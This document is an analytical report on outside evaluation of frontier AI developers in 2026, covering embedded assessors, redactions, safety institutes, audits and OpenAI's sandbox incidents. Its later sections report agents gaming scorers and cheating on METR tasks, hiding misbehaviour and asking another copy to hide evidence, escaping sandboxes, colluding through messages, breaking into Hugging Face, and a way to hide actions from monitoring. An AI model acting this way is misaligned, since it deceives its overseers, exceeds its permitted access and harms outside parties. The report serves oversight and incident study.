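| METR at Anthropic | Six people with access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk staff | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Anthropic may require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review of one chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Narrow scope | Anthropic must approve publication |
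| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months | OpenAI pre-approves the staff they may interview and may withhold some information | OpenAI may request redactions; staff conversations need its confirmation or independent proof |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, from early December | OpenAI approves Transluce's team and each request for more access | OpenAI may request redactions; no results on models used only internally |

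OpenAI's terms for Transluce are stricter than Anthropic's for METR. Transluce, a nonprofit, states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It will examine OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception and manipulation. It is taking no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs.

Critics noticed that the terms fell short of the pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two groups seemed able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She thinks interviews matter because employees can tell outsiders what the outsiders are missing. OpenAI answered that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other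 employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

METR also works inside OpenAI, where it will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest training run of its kind. OpenAI chose the run, but METR sets its own priorities within it. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that OpenAI described the scope as narrower than METR had proposed. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but this detail comes from OpenAI's announcement.

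Two of the conditions could hide what an embedded evaluator is there to find. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system does not cover some of OpenAI's agents. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is not allowed to publish those results. That restriction keeps the public record focused on released models, as the first safety frameworks did.

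Only the developers have the unreleased models and training records, and they employ many of the people who understand them. An evaluator that refused all of the developers' conditions for access would have to test finished products from outside, as most did before. Some conditions are plainly reasonable, such as checking evaluators for security risks and conflicts of interest before giving them access to a company's most valuable files.

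This justifies a developer's control over security better than its control over evidence. OpenAI needs to know who enters the building, but it is less obvious why it should choose whom evaluators interview. So far, the safeguard evaluators have won is the right to describe the limits on their work, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". Transluce will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions, and will give the full report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

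Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, has a different job from OpenAI's other three assessors. It will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the work is primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion but Goodfire turned it down. The work is closer to consulting than to an audit, though it may well make models safer.

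### A finding that Anthropic had reason to dislike

Anthropic's duty to obtain an outside review, and its promises to delay development, depend on its threshold for automated research. In November 2026 METR published two reports on that subject after months of access to internal data and staff. Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but said the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the evaluators also estimated that AI capabilities at Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most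 of the acceleration to AI. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, saying that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

METR therefore had its own analysis and published a conclusion that could harm the developer. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so the researchers also accepted evidence against their own view. This is good evidence that an evaluator can have access without merely repeating the developer's claims. But it is only one case, and METR takes no fees from developers, so it is little guide to what a paid evaluator would do.

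The publication terms mattered more than the payment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR.

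The second reason is serious because the danger in question is speed. But both reasons support the same redactions, so a reader cannot tell which one justified a particular deletion. Outsiders have to trust METR's reading of evidence that METR says had several plausible interpretations. A government institute with suitable security could check the full version without making it public.

### Staff who change sides

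Evaluators and institutes draw on the same small group of specialists as developers. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, had worked at OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, had worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, became head of AI safety at CAISI's predecessor, whose first director, Elizabeth Kelly, later joined Anthropic. Omer Nevo, a co-founder of Irregular, had been a researcher at Google.

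These moves are not evidence of bias. A former employee may know where a company's tests are weak, and some of the industry's harshest critics used to work in it. The greater risk comes from evaluators who hope to join a developer, because they have a reason to avoid offending it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes conflict disclosures and "cool off periods" in its protocols for assessors. Cooling-off periods address this risk directly, but they also make evaluation a less attractive career for people developers would hire at once.

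A shared background can also narrow what people look for, even if nobody is hoping for a favour. Specialists who learned the subject inside a few companies may find the same dangers plausible. Hiring from fields such as accident investigation or public health would help with this more than restricting the jobs staff can take later.

### The British and American institutes

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In announcing the change, the government named chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the US Department of Commerce turned its own AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The department wanted CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks, such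 as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to look for hidden weaknesses and foreign influence in rival countries' AI systems.

Both lists describe people or states using AI to cause harm. Neither puts much emphasis on a model causing harm by itself, which was a central worry when Britain created its institute. The American word "demonstrable" could share the drawback of OpenAI's requirement that a threat be measurable.

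AISI's work has been broader than its announcement. In July 2025 it launched a £15 million research programme on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their developers intend. Its researchers also worked on the 2026 study of AI persuasion, although the government had not named persuasion as one of the threats. This suggests that listing threats in a press release constrains an institute less than listing them in a statute.

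AISI put its funding at £66 million a year in 2025, while Congress had provided up to $10 million for the American institute in 2024. Both sums paid for an organisation as a whole, so the staff could in principle move money to a new danger, which the officials who ran BioShield could not do. The institutes therefore have named priorities but not, strictly speaking, budgets tied to named threats. A small budget can have a similar effect, however, because an institute that can afford only a few teams will probably assign them to the threats its minister has listed.

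Both institutes get their money from taxpayers rather than developers, but they have depended on developers for access to models. In August 2024 the American institute signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. In return, it was to advise the companies on safety improvements. Such an agreement gives a government little leverage if a company withdraws.

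CAISI also has a commercial role. It is part of the Commerce Department, which exists to promote American business and asked CAISI to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Japan's nuclear regulator similarly belonged to a ministry that promoted nuclear power, although the comparison is limited because CAISI does not license anything. In September 2025 CAISI published a critical evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Criticising a foreign rival suits both its evaluation role and its commercial one, so a critical report on an American company would be a harder test of its independence.

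### Grants for safety research

Most of the researchers who might discover an unlisted danger depend on grants, so the wording of calls for proposals matters. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, invited proposals to improve tests of AI capabilities. It expected to give $200,000 to $5 million for projects lasting six months to two years. Universities, nonprofits and companies could apply, although it held companies to a higher standard. The call specified a kind of research rather than a disaster, so applicants could propose tests for dangers that no framework listed.

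Other programmes are also defined by a research problem. AISI's alignment programme, which Anthropic helped to fund, concerns how to keep AI systems under control, whatever harm they might do. AISI's earlier grants for "systemic" safety funded research on how AI affects institutions and infrastructure, so applicants could suggest their own hazards.

The AI Safety Fund, which several large developers and philanthropists set up in 2023 with more than $10 million, has come closer to directing money at named threats. It has issued calls for proposals on biosecurity and cybersecurity, which already dominate the developers' frameworks. Its grants therefore tend to support research on dangers that companies already expect. That work is useful, and companies have good reason to pay for it, but someone with evidence of a different danger would have to look elsewhere for funding.

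General support grants leave the recipient the most freedom. Apollo could spend Open Philanthropy's $2.2 million on whatever it thought important, without fitting the work to a call for proposals. This freedom depends on the donor's trust, which an established group can earn more easily than an unknown researcher with a strange result. Donors also choose whom to trust partly by whether the organisation shares their view of the risks, so that view may already have influenced who received the grant.

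The American preparedness grants after 2001 were much more rigid than AI safety funding, because Congress had written their purpose into law. AI safety researchers can choose among governments, foundations and companies, and a foundation can change its call for proposals without asking Congress. The named-threat mechanism appears in parts of AI safety funding, but there is little sign that it controls all of it.

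### From voluntary access to audits

In 2026 lawmakers began to turn outside evaluation into formal auditing. Illinois SB 315 provides for yearly audits from 2028. OpenAI and Anthropic backed two California bills about auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405.

A yearly audit requirement removes the developer's choice of whether to have an audit and makes it harder to postpone one when the results might be embarrassing. The requirement does less to make the audit independent if the developer hires and pays the auditor, as companies usually do for financial audits. And if the auditor's task is to check that a company has followed its own safety framework, even a perfect audit will miss any danger that the framework leaves out.

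SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let California's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification would have been voluntary and would have given developers some protection in lawsuits over harm caused by their models. Developers could have chosen among the approved bodies, so if those bodies depended on certification fees, they would have had a reason to compete by being lenient. The main check on leniency would have been the attorney general's power to withdraw approval.

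AB 1405, in its 2025 form, would have created a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. A register makes it easier to trace a bad auditor from one client to the next, but it doesn't change who pays auditors and can't make them look for unexpected dangers.

In the White House accord of September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and other leading developers agreed to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The commitment is voluntary, and the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders can examine. OpenAI says its arrangements with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce support its commitments under the accord. On that reading, a developer can satisfy the accord with assessors it chose and whose access it controls.

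These assessments vary in scope. Apollo will test four claims about whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and SecureBio is reviewing a chapter on a threat that every major framework lists. METR has more freedom to search for failures that OpenAI's existing tests missed. Transluce will examine the quality of the tests themselves, which is the best protection of the four against scenario reuse. But OpenAI chose alignment and safeguards for all four assessors to examine, so none of them has a general mandate to ask which other disasters the company should prepare for.

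A pooled fund of the kind Anthropic says it would prefer could separate some of these powers. Developers would pay a compulsory levy, and a public body would use the money to appoint the auditor and would set the audit's questions. The auditor would then not depend on the company for its next contract. But unless the auditor had a legal right to access the models, the developer could still limit the audit by restricting that access.

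A lawsuit is one way to get evidence from a company without its invitation. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, the same week the company announced its four assessors. In an American civil case, each side can normally demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. Japan's parliamentary inquiry obtained evidence in a similar way, but only after the reactors had melted down.

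## AI tests and the incidents of 2026 that fell outside them

An evaluator with good access to a model still has to choose what to test. Most tests of dangerous abilities start from the threats in the developers' safety frameworks, so they could keep a scenario from being questioned, as Japan's nuclear drills did. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems while OpenAI was testing them. The test measured how well they could attack computers, but not whether they would attack a target they hadn't been assigned.

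### Two tests and the scenarios behind them

The laboratory trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues started from the scenario of a novice who uses a chatbot to make a virus, so its participants were novices. A large effect would have supported that scenario, but the trial could also contradict part of it, because people can fail at real laboratory work whatever the planners expect.

However, a trial of this design can't show whether novices are the right people to worry about, or detect harm that a model causes without a user asking for it.

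ExploitGym, a test of computer attacks, has a similar limit. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent must use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. According to OpenAI's technical report on the July incident, the company runs such tests before it releases a model, to decide which safeguards the model needs. It switches off the filters that normally block dangerous requests so that the result reflects the model's full ability.

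This test's scenario is a person directing a model at a chosen target. A high score is good evidence that the model could help such a person, but a low score is harder to interpret because the agent may have lacked skill or time, or the task may have been impossible. In OpenAI's own tests, 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any model, and the ExploitGym paper had said that some might have no solution. Neither score measures what an agent would do to computers outside the task.

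Some evaluators state such limits openly. METR called OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a "low-risk incremental improvement" for two threats only, the automation of AI research and "rogue replication", in which a model copies itself and operates outside human control. Citing that verdict as evidence that the model was safe in general would be scenario reuse.

### How METR scored a model that cheated

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model succeeds at in half of its attempts, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that the test has more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, and that METR normally counts cheating as failure.

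That rule stopped working in June 2026. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR published three estimates.

| How METR treats attempts that involved cheating | Time horizon in hours | 95% range in hours |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
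| Leaves them out | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| As successes | over 270 | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Leaving out the cheating doesn't help much, because it removes the data from several of the longest and most informative tasks, and the resulting range extends beyond five years of full-time work. Counting cheating as failure makes sense if a model cheats because it can't do the task, but a model might also cheat on tasks it could have done honestly.

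METR said that none of the three figures was a robust measurement. It could have reported only the 11.3 hours from its standard method, but it explained that the method had broken down, which is close to the opposite of dismissing outlier evidence.

METR still had to reach a conclusion about risk. It judged that the model couldn't fully automate AI research, relying partly on the long-term trend in AI abilities and partly on other test scores that OpenAI supplied. This was a reasonable fallback, but a long-term trend doesn't predict sudden changes well, and using the scores made METR more dependent on the company it was checking.

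OpenAI has also withdrawn its support for two coding benchmarks after auditing them and finding them inadequate. A company attached to its tests would have had little reason to audit them. But the withdrawals are only weak evidence of how OpenAI would treat a challenge to its safety framework. A coding benchmark is easier to give up than a threat scenario, because dropping a benchmark does not require changing any safeguard or promise to halt development.

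METR's treatment of the model's bad behaviour is more open to criticism, because it may sound like explaining away bad news. The model had concealed some of its misbehaviour, and OpenAI reported incidents that included attempts to instruct another copy to hide evidence. METR called the discovery of these problems "a reassuring sign", since it suggested that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous tendencies. METR added that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to hide it. This reasoning is at least consistent, since finding problems can only reassure people if not finding them would worry them.

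Detecting misbehaviour does not ensure that anyone will stop it. METR also gave OpenAI credit for monitoring its internal deployments, but OpenAI later said its monitoring of models' reasoning had concentrated on internal coding rather than research work such as tests. On 26 June, the day METR published its evaluation, agents in an ExploitGym test took control of one of OpenAI's internal servers.

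### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents were supposed to work in sandboxes, isolated computing environments where they could not contact one another or reach the internet. After OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, agents used an internal server to exchange messages, and some reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into part of the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and copied four private collections of code.

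Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had not intended to release, but some came from GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed outside account. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. The three spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents had joined the attack.

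The two accounts differ on the purpose of the attack. OpenAI says the agents were looking online for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked. The agents found a way to generate the flags within hours, but they assumed in their written reasoning that the program would also check how they had obtained them. Hundreds of agents were trying to get around a check that, as far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had not included.

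The difference affects what would prevent a repeat. If the agents were trying to get the answers, OpenAI could keep answers off the internet. If they were trying to deceive the scorer, the same behaviour could appear in any test or training task that a computer program grades.

Unsolved tasks played a large part in this behaviour. They made up 22 percent of ExploitGym (198 of 898 tasks) but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* argued for retiring ExploitGym because perhaps 30 to 40 percent of its target programs are impossible to attack in the intended way. Retiring it would remove one cause, but similar behaviour had already appeared in ordinary training.

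Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew of its own involvement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. An alert about suspicious activity in its own network on 19 July led OpenAI to evidence of the connection on 20 July, and OpenAI (2026) announced it on 21 July. The announcement came eight days after the intrusion ended, and seven of those days passed before OpenAI detected the connection. The public learned of the earlier problems only in August, about three months after the first of them.

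Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that four outside services besides Hugging Face were involved, though OpenAI did not name them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

Models from Anthropic, Meta and Google also reached outside companies during evaluations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, Anthropic had reported agents that escaped their sandboxes to cheat on tasks, and METR had documented dozens of further incidents across all the major AI companies. Few of these cases are publicly documented in as much detail as the Hugging Face attack, but they make it hard to blame the problem on one company's carelessness.

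### Warnings from May to July

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. The company's chronology gives the details.

| Date in 2026 | Event | OpenAI's response at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | Agents with unworkable training tasks look for a way onto the internet and begin leaving one another messages | None reported |
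| 26 May | Agents get onto the internet | At about this time, an internal team notices the messages and the forbidden access |
| 27 June | A security tool detects suspicious activity, which staff trace to ExploitGym | On-call staff advise that there is no need to stop the test |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken over an internal server | OpenAI takes the server offline, fixes the weaknesses it has found and resumes cyber tests two days later |
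| 19 July | A security tool detects unusual activity linked to another ExploitGym test | OpenAI stops the tests and discovers the link to Hugging Face the next day |

Contrary evidence therefore existed for about two months before the break-in, but it is less clear whether it reached people who could act on it. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incidents did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although the staff who investigated the June alert had identified the board. The warning stalled inside the organisation, much as Bert Dunn's did at Babcock & Wilcox before Three Mile Island.

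The decision of 27 June is closer to dismissal, because the people who received the alert could at least have recommended stopping the test. OpenAI's report gives no reason for their advice. They may have made the natural mistake of discounting signs of hacking because they expected a hacking test to produce them. If so, the most serious warnings came from the kind of test where staff were most likely to discount them.

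OpenAI later called the incident "an outlier scenario" that required a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents. Its own evidence suggests the combination was less rare, since impossible tasks and messages between agents had already occurred together in May. During one training run for the main model, the agents probed forbidden parts of their environment more and more often, and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply. Training had sometimes rewarded such behaviour, because an agent that cheated successfully got credit for completing the task.

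OpenAI called the incident an outlier but still changed its monitoring, its networks and its training methods.

### What the safety frameworks had foreseen

The frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and California's 2025 law already addressed part of this danger, since each had some rules for models used only inside the company. These rules mostly cover models doing the company's ordinary work.

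A test is different because the developer deliberately removes safeguards to see what the model can do. OpenAI had recognised the danger in its engineering, since its sandboxes were meant to block unauthorised network traffic. It says it had balanced security against usefulness based on how it understood the threat at the time.

That understanding did not include hundreds of agents sharing their discoveries. A capability threshold applies to one model, and a test normally scores each agent separately. In the July attack, some agents risked spoiling their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the others. Separate scores could therefore have understated the agents' combined ability.

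OpenAI also found that its models attacked out-of-scope infrastructure less than a hundredth as often when they ran with the instructions and software it uses in its products. The company had therefore strongly protected its released products but left those protections out of the tests that were supposed to come before release.

### Pauses, offline training and safety cases

OpenAI says that immediately after the incident it paused its most advanced models in research settings where they could run code. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model involved. In August it announced that it had paused parts of its training for two weeks. Smaller training runs and tests continued, but the largest planned runs stayed on hold.

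OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, and the computing overhead of its new monitoring was about 20 percent, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains, the company used the existing framework to classify Astra as its first model at the Critical cyber level. The thresholds therefore remained in use during the revision.

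On 20 September another research model reached the internet during training. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the new monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models and resumed on 1 October after cutting them off from the open internet.

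InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) describes OpenAI's plan to train models on stored copies of web pages and simulated websites. Some insiders had doubted that isolation was practical. An OpenAI security engineer wrote in September that thousands of researchers build and change training environments that need many different tools. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, thought that full separation would mean stationing research teams inside data centres, and questioned whether the safety gain would justify the burden for a company acting alone. OpenAI's stored copies avoid some of that burden. Anthropic had begun limiting its newest models' internet access two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, and had also suspended some evaluations.

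The most ambitious proposal was to require a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system's risks are acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September, three days before it resumed training. The paper argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any training run of this kind for the most advanced models. It calls full safety cases "aspirational", however, because each new level of AI ability brings unexpected behaviour, and says a framework for them is still in preparation.

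By the last weeks of 2026, offline training had replaced the September pause. Full safety cases were still only a goal when OpenAI last set out its plans for them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides the company's safeguards into three stages. Models in research stay inside sandboxes, models in internal use undergo alignment tests and close monitoring, and released models need protection against both misuse and misbehaviour. The first two stages are a clear addition to the original picture, in which the main danger began with release.

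### How deep the changes went

OpenAI moved to offline training 74 days after the alert of 19 July. But American nuclear regulators also made quick repairs after Three Mile Island and took much longer to make deeper changes, so speed alone is weak evidence of whether a regime has changed the scenario it plans for or only repaired the part that failed.

One piece of OpenAI's evidence reuses a past scenario. The company replayed the records of the July incident through its expanded monitoring. In the replay, the system alerted staff about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before the break-in. OpenAI had improved the monitoring with this incident in mind, so a miss would have been surprising. The replay is a sensible check that the repair works, but it is weak evidence that the monitoring would catch a different kind of incident. Alaska's governor similarly ordered Alyeska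 to prepare for another spill the size of the last one.

The September escape was a better test, because nobody had designed it and the system caught it quickly, but it again involved a model reaching the internet. OpenAI tested its defences more thoroughly by using AI agents to attack them. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes escapes from strengthened sandboxes, new routes to the internet and communication between isolated tasks. The company fixed these flaws before resuming training.

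METR and Redwood found further flaws in OpenAI's monitoring system during an external pilot review from 21 July to 11 August, including a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They examined the system as it stood on or before 21 July, so their findings may not apply to the expanded version. OpenAI said it had since patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. The public received a broad summary of the 61-page report given to OpenAI.

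The human side of the July incident got much less outside scrutiny than the agents' actions. Wijk and colleagues could investigate what the agents did, but not OpenAI's own investigation, its planned remedies or the incidents in May. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also notes how narrow a period they could examine. Nobody outside the company was asked to establish why staff had let the test continue on 27 June, the kind of question Japan's parliamentary inquiry put to NISA and TEPCO.

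The investigators also acknowledged, with unusual candour, a pressure that amounts to a mild form of co-dependence. They knew that harsh treatment might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. They said this had affected some of their judgements about drafting and redactions, but they stood by their conclusions.

METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the causes of the most serious ones, with independent researchers doing or at least reviewing the work. After Three Mile Island, the NRC's routine rating of incidents served a similar purpose. Under such a system, someone would have had to assess the agents' messages in May, whether or not a manager found them alarming.

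### The argument that these were configuration errors

A sceptic could accept all of this and still deny that any scenario failed, arguing that OpenAI ran a dangerous test in a badly secured environment, ignored its alarms and later fixed both problems. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) takes a similar view. The immediate causes support this argument. Many tests shared the same login details, some tasks were impossible, and the September escape began with an incorrect network setting. If the sceptic is right, better engineering is enough and the threat lists can stay as they are.

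But ordinary mistakes don't explain why the agents looked for them. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI concluded the July incident was a failure of alignment as much as of security. Some of the flaws the agents used were previously unknown, so checking the settings could not have removed them. OpenAI warns in its technical report that capable agents may find and exploit a single misconfiguration in an otherwise perfect system. Large computer networks always contain some mistakes, so a plan that is safe only if there are none is as optimistic as Alyeska's assumption of flawless communications.

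The configuration errors of 2026 explain how the agents got out, and the habit of treating release as the main point of danger helps explain why safeguards were weaker before release. Fixing the errors would not change that habit, just as replacing the stuck valve at Three Mile Island would not have corrected the operators' training.

Offline training will provide some evidence on which explanation matters more. If serious incidents stop, the sceptics were largely right about what needed fixing. But offline training can't settle the question completely, because customers will want agents that can use the internet, and OpenAI will then have to rely on the models' behaviour and on its monitoring.
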